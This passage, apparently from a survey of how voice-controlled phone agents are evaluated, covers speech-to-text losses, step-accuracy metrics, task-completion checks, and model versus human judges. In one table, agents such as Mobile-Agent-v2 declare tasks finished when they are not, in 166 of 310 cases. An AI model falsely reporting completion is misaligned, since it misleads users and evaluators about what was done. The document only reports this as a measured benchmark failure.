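Counting details instead of words raises the correlation with task results from 0.220 to 0.349, which is about half of the improvement over word error rate. Weighting the details the way the task does raises it to 0.466. The weighted measure still accounts for only about 22% of the variation in task results (0.466 squared), compared with 5% for word error rate. Most of the remaining variation presumably reflects how hard the tasks are and how reliably the agent works.

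The second column matters more to someone who only wants to choose a recogniser, and there the best existing alternative does at least as well. But those ten averages involve only two recognisers, whose results differ so much that most reasonable measures would tell them apart. The abstract also credits the improvement to "32 hours of real human speech", but the task results behind the correlations used synthetic speech, and the seven hours recorded for OSWorld were not used.

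The amount of information a transcription retains doesn't predict the agent's success. Across the 50 tasks, Parakeet's plain transcriptions retained an average of 7.7% of the information, yet the agent scored 22.6% with them. Correcting the transcriptions tripled the retained information to 23.2%, but the score didn't change, probably because the agent could already repair some errors itself, for instance by finding a file whose name resembled the garbled one. A phone agent could similarly match a misspelled name to the right contact.

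### Agents that take audio directly

Some newer agents skip transcription and pass the sound straight to a model that accepts audio. Without a transcript there is no word error rate, so the only way to measure the loss is to compare the agents' scores on spoken and written commands.

In *UITron-Speech*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an agent from the Chinese delivery company Meituan that takes spoken commands. They used the speech generator ChatTTS to read written instructions from existing collections aloud in randomly chosen synthetic voices. They trained one copy of a model on speech and another on text, and tested both on ScreenSpot, a set of 1,272 instructions that each refer to one item on a phone, desktop or web screen. The speech version found the right item 79.1% of the time and the text version 80.7%, a difference of about 20 items.

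Two changes raised the speech version to 83.5%. Training on a mixture of 70% speech and 30% text brought it to 81.0%. A second look, in which the agent enlarges the area around its first choice and chooses again, added the other 2.5 points. The final figure is 2.8 points above the text version, but it doesn't show that speech works better than text, because the second look doesn't depend on speech and Han and colleagues didn't report a text version that used it.

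Han and colleagues also compared speech and text at different command lengths, using recorded tests on phone tasks that they scored step by step. Speech did as well as text or better below 150 characters, roughly 25 to 30 English words, and clearly worse above that. Most everyday commands are well under this length, but test designers often write longer requests.

Sound from the phone itself causes another problem. *OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 709 recorded phone tasks, some of which depended on sounds or moving pictures, such as tapping a button when a video's narrator pauses. Replacing the written instruction with a synthetic voice changed Gemini 3 Pro's step accuracy by about 0.1 points on tasks with static screens, but lowered it by 5.3 points on tasks where sound or video also mattered. A test on silent screens would miss this loss for someone who talks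 to the phone while it is playing something.

The largest published drop from text to speech is in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which tested customer-service agents on 278 tasks such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. A language model played the customer, speaking through a speech generator. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with accents, noise and interruptions.

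The first part of that drop reflects more than the switch to speech, because GPT-5 is a different model from the voice models and has time to reason before it answers. GPT-4.1, an older text model that doesn't reason first, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice model. The second part is a fairer comparison, since each voice model did the same tasks with both kinds of audio. On the retail tasks, the three models' average fell from 55% to 51% with noise, 47% with interruptions and other disturbances, 44% with accents, and 38% with all of these combined. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and Google's by only one, though all the accents were synthetic.

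Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed conversations from tasks that text models could do or that voice models usually completed with clean audio. The first serious mistake was a transcription error in 26 of them and a reasoning error by the agent in 29. Many agents got stuck at the start, when they had to take down a name or email address to identify the customer.

The τ-voice tasks are conversations in which agents change records in a database without operating a screen. A long call gives an agent many chances to misunderstand, while a command like "order a pizza" may give it only one, but a phone agent also has to find its way through the app. The τ-voice figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a phone agent would lose. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, 2026) turned written tool-call tests into synthetic speech and found much smaller losses, between 1.8 and 4.8 points on one set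 of tasks, depending on the model.

### Synthetic, scripted and spontaneous speech

Most of these tests use synthetic speech because it is cheap and easy to repeat. To measure how well it substitutes for human speech, Tuncer and colleagues made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish sentences that volunteers had read aloud on their own devices, and ran both versions through six recognisers. They then calculated how many randomly chosen human recordings would estimate the real word error rate as well as the synthetic copies did.

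Synthetic speech in a standard voice from one speech generator was worth about nine recordings. It was too easy to recognise, so its word error rate was 5.7 percentage points too low. The best copies, which imitated both the speaker's voice and the sound of the original recording, were worth 122 recordings (confidence interval 49 to 239). With 19 recognisers instead of six, the best figure was 70. A voice that sounds more like the speaker isn't always better for testing. A third generator produced the closest imitations, but they were so easy to recognise that all 507 were worth only three recordings.

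With one of the speech generators, the six recognisers ranked in the same order on every set of synthetic copies as on the human recordings. Synthetic speech is therefore a reasonable way to choose between recognisers, though a poor way to predict how many errors users will get.

The gap in error rates between synthetic and real speech can be far larger when a recogniser was trained on synthetic speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), one such system had a word error rate of 2.1% on synthetic children's voices and 16.4% on recordings of real children.

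The most direct comparison for agents is in *VoxMind* (2026), which tests a spoken assistant that makes tool calls on the same 150 requests, once as synthetic speech and once as human recordings. The assistant chose the right tool for 140 of the synthetic requests and 129 of the human ones, and got the details right for 101 and 91 respectively. However, 60 of the human recordings contained deliberate stuttering, hesitation or background noise, so the difference doesn't come only from the voices being human.

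People reading a script speak differently from people deciding what to say. *Talk2Agent* acknowledges that real users might leave out or paraphrase a web address rather than read out every symbol. Unplanned speech also includes pauses, which can end a command early. *VoiceAlign* (Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah, 2026) studied people editing text by voice with systems that discard an unfinished command after a pause of one or two seconds. In tests with 12 people, adding a program that waited longer and used a language model to reword the command halved command failures on an existing system. Many of those failures occurred because the existing system required fixed phrases, which a phone agent doesn't need. But a phone agent can still cut someone off halfway through "order a pizza with, um, no onions", and a test that plays complete recordings can't detect this.

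The table compares the speech in the tests that come closest to a phone agent, along with Talk2Agent and τ-voice.

| Test | What the agent works on | Speech | Comparison with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues, 278 commands | Single phone screens | Human, in the speaker's own words | No |
| Vu and colleagues, user study | A working phone | Human, live | No |
| Han and colleagues | Stored phone, desktop and web screens | Synthetic | Yes |
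| Henry and colleagues | Stored phone tasks | Synthetic | Yes |
| *Talk2Agent*, OSWorld | A running desktop computer | Human, read from a script | Yes |
| *Talk2Agent*, WildClawBench | A running command line | Synthetic | Yes |
| Ray and colleagues | Customer-service conversations | Synthetic | Yes, but with different models |

None of the phone tests compares recorded human speech with text. The nearest substitute is the OSWorld tasks, where the agent also has to navigate a screen and speech lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. The speakers read prepared scripts, so this probably understates the loss for people who improvise their commands. The easiest first test on a phone would be to run the recordings of the 278 commands through a speech recogniser, transcribe the same recordings by hand, and give both versions to the same agent. This would measure the loss on single commands but not on whole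 tasks.

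## Scoring single commands and steps

Once a phone agent has the text of a command, the smallest thing researchers can score is a single decision about which action to take on the current screen and which item to act on. They score these decisions either for separate commands or for the steps of a recorded task.

### Exact match and F1

Vu and colleagues wrote down the correct sequence of actions, with their targets, for each of their 278 commands. An action is something the phone can do, such as PRESS or ENTER_TEXT, and its target is the screen item it affects. Exact match is the share of commands for which the agent's whole sequence matches the correct one.

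The F1 score gives partial credit. Vu and colleagues calculated it once for actions and once for targets:

F1 = 2 × (items that appear in both answers) / (items in the agent's answer + items in the correct answer)

Suppose someone looking at a delivery app says "type pizza and hit search". The correct answer is to enter "pizza" in the search box and then press the search button.

| The agent's answer | Exact match | Action F1 | Target F1 |
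|---|---|---|---|
| Enter text in the search box, press the search button | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enter text in the search box, then stop | 0 | 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67 | 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67 |
| Enter text in the search box, press the filter button | 0 | 2 × 2 / (2 + 2) = 1 | 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 |

The published score is the average over all commands. If a command needs only one action and the agent gives one, its F1 is either 0 or 1. For such commands, the average action F1 is the share with the right action, the average target F1 is the share with the right target, and exact match can't be higher than either.

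### GptVoiceTasker's 278 commands

Four of the 31 people who supplied the commands had never used a voice assistant, and six used one every day. Vu and colleagues showed them screenshots, each with a task, and recorded what they said. The researchers then labelled each command with the action and target they thought the speaker meant.

The GptVoiceTasker paper also tested five other systems on the same commands. Three were older language-processing models trained on 1,384 artificial commands, which left them poorly prepared for the way people talk. One of these was the parser from Voicify, an earlier voice-control tool. The fourth used an earlier prompting method with GPT-4, the model GptVoiceTasker also uses. The fifth was GptVoiceTasker with the worked examples and step-by-step reasoning removed from its prompt.

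| System | Action F1 | Target F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GptVoiceTasker | 91.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Earlier GPT-4 method | 83.4% | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| Voicify's parser | 58.8% | 64.0% | 47.5% |
| BERT-LSTM | 59.7% | 57.3% | 41.4% |
| Seq2Seq | 47.6% | 35.6% | 25.2% |

GptVoiceTasker scored 58.4% on exact match with the plain prompt, so the prompt design added about 26 points. The older models mostly failed on unexpected wording. Voicify's parser handled "back" correctly but interpreted "return to last page" as "swipe down".

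In Vu and colleagues' table, the earlier GPT-4 method has a slightly higher target F1 than GptVoiceTasker, by a margin equivalent to about two commands, although they write that GptVoiceTasker beat every other system on every measure. The GPT-4 method found the right item about as often as GptVoiceTasker but sometimes chose the wrong action, for example by confusing "up" with "down". GptVoiceTasker's exact match and target F1 are equal, which suggests that it almost always chose the right action when it found the right item, so its errors were mostly choices of the wrong item.

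The table's 84.7% can't come from a single run of the 278 commands, because 235 correct commands would give 84.5%, the figure in the abstract, and 236 would give 84.9%. It could be an average over several runs, since GPT-4 doesn't always give the same answer twice. For example, 706 correct answers in three runs would give 84.7%. Three runs would also explain the plain prompt's 58.4%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of commands either. The other four systems' exact-match scores all do.

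The introduction's claim of "over 90%" is harder to defend. The only figure above 90% in GptVoiceTasker's row is the action F1 of 91.7%, which counts pressing the wrong button as fully correct if a press was the right action. By exact match, the system got 43 of the 278 commands wrong, or more than one in seven.

### Step accuracy in AndroidControl

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, a collection of recordings that many later papers use to test phone agents. Han and colleagues used it for their speech-driven agent. Over a year, 20 paid annotators recorded 15,283 tasks in 833 apps on real phones. For each task they wrote a goal, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am", and before every action they typed a short description, such as "set the hours to 6".

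These descriptions allow two versions of the test. In the easier one, the agent gets the description of each step and only has to find the right button. In the harder one, it gets only the goal. Vu and colleagues' 278 commands resemble the easier version, because a person had already looked at the screen and decided what should happen.

With each stored screen, the agent gets a list of the human's earlier actions, even if it chose different ones. *ScaleTrack* (2025), which tests another agent on AndroidControl, describes those actions in the annotators' own words. An agent that opens the wrong menu at step two therefore still sees the right screen at step three, with a correct account of the steps that led to it. It never has to deal with its own mistakes or gets a chance to correct them.

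Li and colleagues count a step as correct if the type of action, the target and any typed text are all right. A tap anywhere inside the target's rectangle counts. They treat Android's "back" action as equivalent to tapping a Back button on the screen, and opening an app directly as equivalent to tapping its name. They trained PaLM 2S, a small Google model, on the human recordings and tested it on new ones. Its step accuracy depended heavily on the version of the test and on the apps.

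| Steps tested | Agent gets only the goal | Agent gets each step described |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of apps as in training | 70.8% | 83.2% |
| Apps absent from training | 58.5% | 78.5% |
| Google's own apps (sample of 500 steps) | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Other companies' apps (same sample) | 58.7% | 85.0% |

One model's step accuracy ranges from under 59% to nearly 87%. The type of app makes a large difference only when the agent has to plan for itself. Google's apps probably label their buttons better, which would help this agent because it worked entirely from the text list of on-screen elements.

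The rules also vary from paper to paper. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) gives three scores for AndroidControl. The first is the share of steps with the right type of action. The second, grounding accuracy, is the share of taps that land no farther from the correct point than 14% of the screen's width. The third, step success rate, is stricter. A tap has to land inside the target's rectangle, typed text has to match, and a scroll has to go in the right direction.

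The 14% rule is generous. Li and colleagues print the layout of one settings screen, which is 1,080 pixels wide and has a Wi-Fi switch 226 pixels above a Bluetooth switch. Fourteen percent of the width is 151 pixels. If the correct point is the middle of the Wi-Fi switch, an agent that taps the upper part of the Bluetooth switch gets credit for grounding, even though it has turned off the wrong thing. Step success rate counts the same tap as an error. Anyone comparing two "accuracy" figures for AndroidControl first has to check which of the three scores each one is.

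Researchers also count different steps. Li and colleagues drop recorded taps that hit no listed item, merge tapping a text box with typing into it, and add a final step where the agent must declare the task finished. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) skips steps whose correct action the model can't perform. That is a fair way to score the model, but a user who needs one of those actions will still be stuck.

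### Valid routes that count as errors

Tests based on recorded sessions usually count only the annotator's route as correct, even when others are just as good. *DigiData* (2025), a newer collection of phone recordings, gives an example of a goal that a user can reach by using the search bar, scrolling through menus, or jumping through an alphabetical index.

*MobiBench* (2025), a test that accepts several routes, reports an average of 2.95 valid actions per step. An agent that chose at random among three valid actions would match the recording on about a third of steps without making a mistake. Real agents match much more often because they and the annotators usually prefer the obvious route, but small differences in preference add up over a task. A flawless agent that agrees with the annotator on 95% of steps would match the whole recording on only 77% of five-step tasks (0.95⁵).

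Rawles and colleagues devised an early version of the matching method for Android in the Wild. They gave each task a partial score, the share of its actions that matched, and a complete score if every action matched. They also had people watch the agents attempt some of the tasks. These people usually passed more tasks than had earned a complete score, because they accepted other valid routes.

In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) looked for faults in the AndroidControl benchmark to find out how much it understates agents' abilities. They work for a BMW joint venture that wants small agents to run inside cars. They collected the items that three strong agents had all failed, used a language model to look for unclear instructions, wrong answers and missing alternatives, and had human experts check a sample of its corrections. They concluded that about 30% of the benchmark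 had such problems. On the corrected version, the large model Qwen3-VL-235B scored 76.5%, about 15 points more than before, and the much smaller InfiGUI-R1 rose 11 points to over 70%.

The faults are probably real, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Leung and colleagues reviewed only items that all three agents, including Qwen3-VL-235B and InfiGUI-R1, had failed, so corrections could only raise those two agents' scores. They did not check whether any agent had got credit for matching a wrong answer in the recording. Some of the gain may also come from replacing a rule that required a tap at almost exactly the right point with one that accepts a tap anywhere on the button, as Li and colleagues' rule always had.

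The recorded half of *ElderBench* deals with the problem in advance. Annotators demonstrated each task in several ways, and software merged matching screens into a map of the task. The agent passes if it reaches the end of the map by any recorded route and then declares the task finished. Taps can miss by up to 50 pixels, and typed text doesn't have to match exactly. This is a clear improvement, but an agent still fails if it finds a route that no annotator demonstrated.

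*GUI-Libra* (2026) includes a mathematical analysis of when step scores predict success on a running phone. One source of error is that recorded tests accept only one answer, so they mark other valid routes as wrong and make agents look worse than they are. The other is that the recordings contain only screens that a person reached while doing the task properly. An agent on a running phone also reaches screens through its own mistakes, and it may be much worse at choosing actions there, so recorded tests can also make it look better than it is. The score alone doesn't show whether it is too low or too high.

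### From step accuracy to whole tasks

The simplest way to estimate task success from step accuracy is to assume that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task:

task success = step accuracy ^ number of steps

Li and colleagues use this formula to calculate that finishing 95% of five-step tasks requires 99% accuracy per step. In their tests, their trained PaLM 2S model had about the same step accuracy on long and short tasks, but it got every step right in 21.3% of five-step tasks and 7.6% of six-step ones.

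The table compares the formula with measured results. The calculation for AutoDroid, the agent from Wen and colleagues, assumes 3.5 steps per task, because at that length the formula makes the two published figures for the GPT-4 version agree.

| Agent | Step accuracy | Steps | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2S on AndroidControl | 64–71% | 5 | 11–18% | 21.3% |
| PaLM 2S on AndroidControl | 64–71% | 6 | 7–13% | 7.6% |
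| AutoDroid with GPT-4 | 90.9% | 3.5 | 72% | 71.3% |
| AutoDroid with Vicuna, a small open model | 57.7% | 3.5 | 15% | 41.1% |
| GptVoiceTasker | 84.7% | 6.7 | 33% | 85.7% |

The formula works fairly well for the first three rows and badly for the last two.

AutoDroid's step accuracy includes the model's decision about whether the task is finished, but its completion rate does not. Vicuna got this decision right only 5.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for taps, which lowered its step accuracy without affecting its completion rate. GPT-4 got it right 93.7% of the time, so leaving the decision out made little difference.

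Wen and colleagues report accuracy by type of decision for three models, and their overall figures are consistent with about one decision in five being whether the task was finished. If each task had one such decision, the average task would have about four ordinary actions. Excluding the decisions about finishing, GPT-4's accuracy is about 90.2% and Vicuna's about 70.7%. Raising these accuracies to the fourth power predicts that the agents would complete 66% and 25% of tasks, but they completed 71.3% and 41.1%.

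The likely reason is that errors aren't independent. Agents make several errors on some hard tasks and none on easy ones. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 100 tasks of five steps each, which is a step accuracy of 90%. If every error falls in a different task, the agent finishes 50 tasks. If the errors are independent, it finishes about 59, and if they all fall in the same ten tasks, it finishes 90.

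A small drop in step accuracy can accompany a larger drop in completion rate. When Wen and colleagues added a filter that hides private information from the model, in a test on five apps, AutoDroid's step accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.9% and its completion rate fell from 75.4% to 69.9%.

The formula fails most clearly for GptVoiceTasker. If it got 84.7% of steps right and could not recover from errors, it would finish about 33% of tasks, given an average of 6.7 steps per task. Vu and colleagues reported 85.7%, which under the formula would require getting 97.7% of steps right.

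One explanation is that in the whole-task test the agent could notice that a tap had done nothing, try something else and use up to three more steps than the human had used. Such recovery is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the agent would have had to repair about 85% of its errors. The scoring rule also helped, because only the final screen had to match. Any route to it was acceptable, which is why Vu and colleagues chose not to score individual steps. The test cases also differed. The 278 commands were single requests that people had phrased in their own words, while the 140 tasks were written instructions for Google's apps and may have been easier for GPT-4. The published results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

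*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* compares six models' step accuracy in recorded tests with their success on AndroidWorld, the live test. The recorded scores accounted for 48% of the variation in live success, and scores on a "semi-online" test, partway between recorded and live, accounted for 62%. With only six models, one unusual result could change either figure considerably.

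## Deciding whether a whole task was completed

A recorded test can count a task as finished if all the agent's actions match the stored ones. In a live test the agent can take any route, so researchers need another rule. Asked to "order a pizza with no onions", the agent might fill the basket and never pay, order a pizza with onions, order two pizzas, or place the right order and then keep tapping until it runs out of steps. Tests differ on which of these attempts count as successes.

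### Comparing the final screen

Vu and colleagues counted a task as completed if GptVoiceTasker, working in exploration mode, reached the last screen of a human demonstration with at most three extra steps. It completed 120 of 140 tasks (85.7%) by this measure. They drew the tasks at random from the Google app recordings in Android in the Wild and checked them by hand. The demonstrations ranged from 1 to 15 steps.

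This rule accepts any route to the right screen. In the Settings app, for example, the agent sometimes searched for an option instead of scrolling through menus as the human had. But the recordings were older than the test, and calendars and search results change from day to day, so somebody had to decide which differences between two screens mattered. Vu and colleagues don't explain how they decided. The rule also ignores everything before the final screen, so an agent that changed an unrelated setting by mistake on the way would pass.

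Vu and colleagues describe two of the 20 failures. For "Check the schedule for Friday next week", the agent opened the right app but couldn't pick the day, because the model didn't have today's date. In the other, the agent ran out of steps looking for the Google Maps settings page, which is behind the user's profile picture. It might have found the page with a higher step limit.

*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), a live test of 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps, checks for particular words instead of comparing whole screens. For each single-app task, annotators listed the text that must appear on the last screen. Software then searches the agent's screenshots for that text, starting from the last one. For a task that involves turning on the phone's notification history, the words are "notification" and "history". Both probably appear on that page whether the switch is on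 or off, so the word check can only rule out attempts that never reached the page. A model judges the remaining attempts.

Vu and colleagues' other whole-task experiment tested the replay mode. They counted an attempt as successful if a single command opened the right feature. They stored one command for each of 75 features, three in each of 25 popular apps (five apps each for messaging, music, alarms, weather and maps).

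The test used two new versions of each saved command. For "Get directions to the nearest supermarket", the reworded version was "Find the nearest supermarket's location", and the version with a changed detail asked for a restaurant instead. The agent succeeded with 62 of the reworded commands (82.7%) and 54 of those with a changed detail (72.0%). It did best with messaging apps, completing 14 of 15 reworded commands and 13 of 15 with a changed detail, compared with 11 and 8 for alarms. Some failures came from pop-up advertisements that hadn't appeared while the researchers were mapping the apps.

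Opening a feature can leave much of a task unfinished. For the command "I want to order spaghetti", Vu and colleagues define the destination as the page of search results, where the user still has to choose a restaurant, fill the basket and pay. The 85.7% measures how well the agent navigated Google's apps without a map, while the 82.7% and 72.0% measure how well it recognised and repeated a saved task in apps the researchers had already mapped. None of the three figures includes errors from speech.

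### Checking the phone's stored data

A program can also check what changed in the phone's data, regardless of what the screen shows. AndroidWorld does this with code that its developers wrote for each task. MobileWorld does it for most of its tasks. Kong and colleagues run the servers for its substitute apps, so their programs can also read the servers' databases.

| What the program checks | Tasks | Example |
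|---|---|---|
| The database on the app's server | 95 | Reply to a post about moussaka with a given sentence |
| Data stored on the phone | 74 | Set a weekend alarm for 8:25 with a given ringtone and no vibration |
| The agent's written answer | 22 | Give the driving distance to Tianjin as a whole number |
| A record that the app itself writes | 10 | Remove the electronic products from a shopping cart |

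Checking the phone's stored data with a program can catch mistakes that don't show on the screen. If the task is to set an alarm for 8:25 with vibration off, and the agent leaves vibration on, the list of alarms may look right, but the stored settings will be wrong. The program also always gives the same result for the same data, which Kong and colleagues consider its main advantage over a model judge.

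A checking program can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Before adding a task, the annotators carried it out themselves and ran the program on the result. If it still rejected their work after five tries, they sent the task back for revision. This finds programs that reject correct work, at least when the work is done the annotator's way, but not programs that accept incorrect work, such as one that looks for the right reply and ignores a second, wrong one.

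Outside researchers can't read the databases of commercial apps like Uber Eats. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a live test of 1,080 tasks in 80 commercial Chinese apps, run on real phones with real accounts. It therefore judges success by rules about what must appear on the screen and where the agent must tap. For a task that asks for a random new profile picture in the video app Bilibili, the agent has to tap "Avatar" or "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle", but it can reach those buttons by any route.

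To check the rules, people reviewed all 1,080 runs of one agent, UI-TARS-1.5, and agreed with the rules on 97.5% of them. Of the 27 disagreements, 22 were successes that the rules had marked as failures, and 5 were failures that the rules had passed. The agent's success rate was 49.9% under the rules and 51.5% under human review.

Any check of this kind also depends on the state of the phone at the start. One task is to turn on the senior mode of the shopping app Pinduoduo, which enlarges the text. If an earlier run left it on, the next agent has nothing to do. Kong and colleagues avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the whole phone before each task. Wu and colleagues can't restore a company's servers, so they have an agent undo the changes after each round, following detailed instructions. Human reviewers found that 92% to 97% of these resets worked, depending on the group of tasks.

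### Checking the steps along the way

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the final screen isn't always enough to judge whether an agent completed a task. In their example, the request is "Buy the cheapest wireless mouse", and an agent that sorts the mice by price and one that picks at random can both end on a purchase page showing a wireless mouse. Their live test, *ProBench*, has 217 tasks in 34 apps, and for 68 of them the agent also has to carry out certain steps on the way, such as sorting by price or applying a filter.

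ProBench can record what the agent did in two ways. After each tap, software can search the list of on-screen elements for the smallest clickable one at that point and record its label, or the developer's name for it if it has no label. Alternatively, a language model can compare the screenshots from before and after the tap and describe what happened. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then gets the list of actions and the last screenshot.

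Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best agent, completing 45.6% of the tasks judged on the final screen alone and 27.9% of those with required steps. The gap probably reflects harder tasks as well as stricter judging, but nobody ran the same tasks under both rules to separate the two effects. In one failure, the agent scrolled through a page of goggles without sorting them and chose a pair as the cheapest.

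Requiring specific steps can also be too strict. An agent that reads every price on the page and correctly picks the cheapest mouse has done what the user wanted, but a judge looking for the sorting step might fail it. If the researchers control the shop's database, as in MobileWorld, they can check whether the chosen mouse has the lowest price, regardless of how the agent found it.

### Model judges

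A model judge can work with almost any app because it doesn't need access to the app's data or separate code for each task. In SPA-Bench, GPT-4o judges each attempt that passed the word check, using the attempt's screenshots and actions. When a task involves several apps, a model first splits it into one part per app, and people review the split. A model then judges the parts in order, and the whole task fails if any part does.

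*ElderBench* uses Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Flash to judge live tasks. The model gets the last screenshot, a sample of the earlier ones and the name of the open Android screen, so it could miss a mistake that happened between sampled screenshots.

The researchers compared the judge's decisions with their own on AutoGLM's 130 live runs and agreed with it on 121 (93.08%). They don't report how many of the nine errors were failures that the judge passed and how many were successes that it failed. AutoGLM's published score is 67 successes out of 130 (51.5%), but the true score could be anywhere from 58 (44.6%), if the judge wrongly passed all nine runs, to 76 (58.5%), if it wrongly failed all nine.

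The effect of a judge's errors on a score can be calculated:

reported success rate = true success rate × share of successes the judge passes + true failure rate × share of failures the judge passes

If a judge passes 95% of true successes and 9% of failures, an agent that completes 50% of its tasks will have a reported score of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 9% = 52%. This judge would agree with people on 93% of the runs, the same rate as the ElderBench judge. Its effect on another agent's score would depend on that agent's true success rate.

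| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 34.8% |
| 50% | 52.0% |
| 70% | 69.2% |
| 90% | 86.4% |

The judge makes weak agents look better and strong agents look worse, so a true gap of 10 points between two agents appears as 8.6.

Two judges with the same 93% agreement can shift a score in opposite directions. For an agent that completes 50% of its tasks, a judge that passes 99% of successes and 13% of failures would report 56%, while one that passes 87% of successes and 1% of failures would report 44%. If researchers publish both of a judge's pass rates, readers can calculate the true score, as long as those rates are the same for every agent.

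That last condition may not hold. The ElderBench judge is also one of the nine systems tested, and it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-VL-Plus, which had the best live score, with 99 of 130 tasks completed. Gemini-3-Flash came second with 91, eight fewer. The judge made nine errors on AutoGLM's runs, the only ones checked, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. In ProBench, the judge and the best agent were the same model.

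Chen and colleagues measure their judging method with F1, calculated from which attempts the method passed and which ones people passed. The method scored 0.926 on English tasks in a single app, 0.884 on Chinese ones and 0.845 on tasks across several apps. F1 doesn't show whether a judge passes too many attempts or too few. If people passed 100 attempts, a judge could get an F1 of 0.93 by passing 87 of them and nothing else, or by passing all 100 and 15 failures as well, so the reported number of successes could be 87 or 115.

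A judge may be less accurate when it has to follow the agent's steps. Yang and colleagues' judge was right on 96.0% of the tasks it judged from the final screen. On tasks with required steps, it was right on 89.7% when it got the labels of the tapped elements and 94.1% when it got a model's descriptions. The last two figures correspond to 61 and 64 of the 68 tasks, so they differ by only three tasks. Yang and colleagues used the labels for their main results.

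### Human judges

Most researchers treat a person's judgement as correct and measure the automatic methods against it. A person can recognise an unusual way of completing the task that the rules don't cover, and can often tell from the screenshots that the agent misunderstood the request.

Having people check every run is too slow and expensive for larger tests. Wu and colleagues tested 12 agents on 1,080 tasks each, a total of 12,960 runs, and their reviewers checked only one agent's 1,080 runs. It is unknown how often their rules for judging completion were wrong about the other 11 agents.

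Human reviewers also make mistakes and disagree, particularly about vague requests. If someone says "order a hamburger meal", one reviewer might accept a cheeseburger and another might not. A reviewer who only has the last screenshot can't tell whether the agent sorted the products by price, and no screenshot can show whether a message reached its recipient. Developers may judge their own agent more generously than its competitors unless somebody hides which agent produced each run.

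### Declaring the task finished

Tests also differ on whether an agent must declare that it has finished, as MobileBench-OL requires. Each agent may use up to three times as many steps as the human demonstration, which leaves out loading screens and advertisements. Wu and colleagues sort the results into four groups. In a success, the agent meets all the conditions and declares the task finished. In an early stop, it declares the task finished when it isn't. In a late stop, it completes the task but carries on until it reaches the step limit. In the remaining runs, it neither completes the task nor declares it finished.

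The table shows the results for the 310 tasks in the basic set, which uses 12 popular apps.

| Agent | Success | Early stop | Late stop | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 189 | 54 | 7 | 60 |
| UI-TARS | 145 | 57 | 23 | 85 |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 144 | 166 | 0 | 0 |
| M3A | 126 | 97 | 5 | 82 |
| T3A | 67 | 229 | 0 | 14 |

UI-TARS and Mobile-Agent-v2 have almost the same score but fail in different ways. Mobile-Agent-v2 reported every task as finished, including the 166 it had not completed. UI-TARS completed 23 tasks but did not stop when they were done. If those counted as successes, it would have 168, compared with 144 for Mobile-Agent-v2.

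SPA-Bench counts a completed task as a success even if the agent stops late, which raises some agents' scores much more than others'. Chen and colleagues report how often each agent declared a task finished and how often it was right, so the scores can be recalculated with late stops excluded. The table covers 150 English tasks in single apps, with all the agents running on GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successes | Successes the agent declared | Published score | Score if the agent must declare |
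|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 96 | 96 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| T3A | 73 | 67 | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| MobileAgentV2 | 65 | 58 | 43.3% | 38.7% |
| SeeAct | 59 | 27 | 39.3% | 18.0% |
| MobileAgent | 58 | 49 | 38.7% | 32.7% |
| AutoDroid | 49 | 45 | 32.7% | 30.0% |

SeeAct falls from fourth place to last. It was rarely wrong when it declared a task finished (3 times out of 30), but it usually kept going until it reached the limit without declaring anything.

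The stricter rule seems better for an agent that takes spoken commands. Someone who is cooking can't easily check whether the agent has finished, and an agent that doesn't notice it has ordered a pizza may order another. But the rule can understate an agent's ability. In ProBench, the small model UI-R1-E-3B scored zero on every group of tasks because its training had included no examples of declaring a task finished. Some of its attempts may have been correct up to that point.

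### Step limits

A task that takes a person ten steps, like the pizza order in GptVoiceTasker's user study, would get very different limits in different tests.

| Test | Limit | Steps allowed for a ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 steps | 10 |
| Vu and colleagues | Three more than the human used | 13 |
| Yang and colleagues | 15 steps | 15 |
| *ElderBench* | 25 steps or 120 seconds | 25 or fewer |
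| Wu and colleagues | Three times the human's steps | 30 |
| Kong and colleagues | 50 steps | 50 |

Vu and colleagues' step limit is generous for short tasks but tight for long ones. It allows four steps for a one-step task but only 18 for a 15-step task, where Wu and colleagues' rule would allow 45. The same agent would therefore do worse on long tasks under Vu and colleagues' rule if it had to explore an unfamiliar app.

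The time limit in ElderBench often matters more than the step limit. Gemini-3-Flash took an average of 8 seconds to choose each action, so it could take at most 15 actions within the 120-second limit. Zhipu's GLM-4.6V took about 13 seconds per action, so it would run out of time after nine and couldn't finish a ten-step pizza order even without mistakes.

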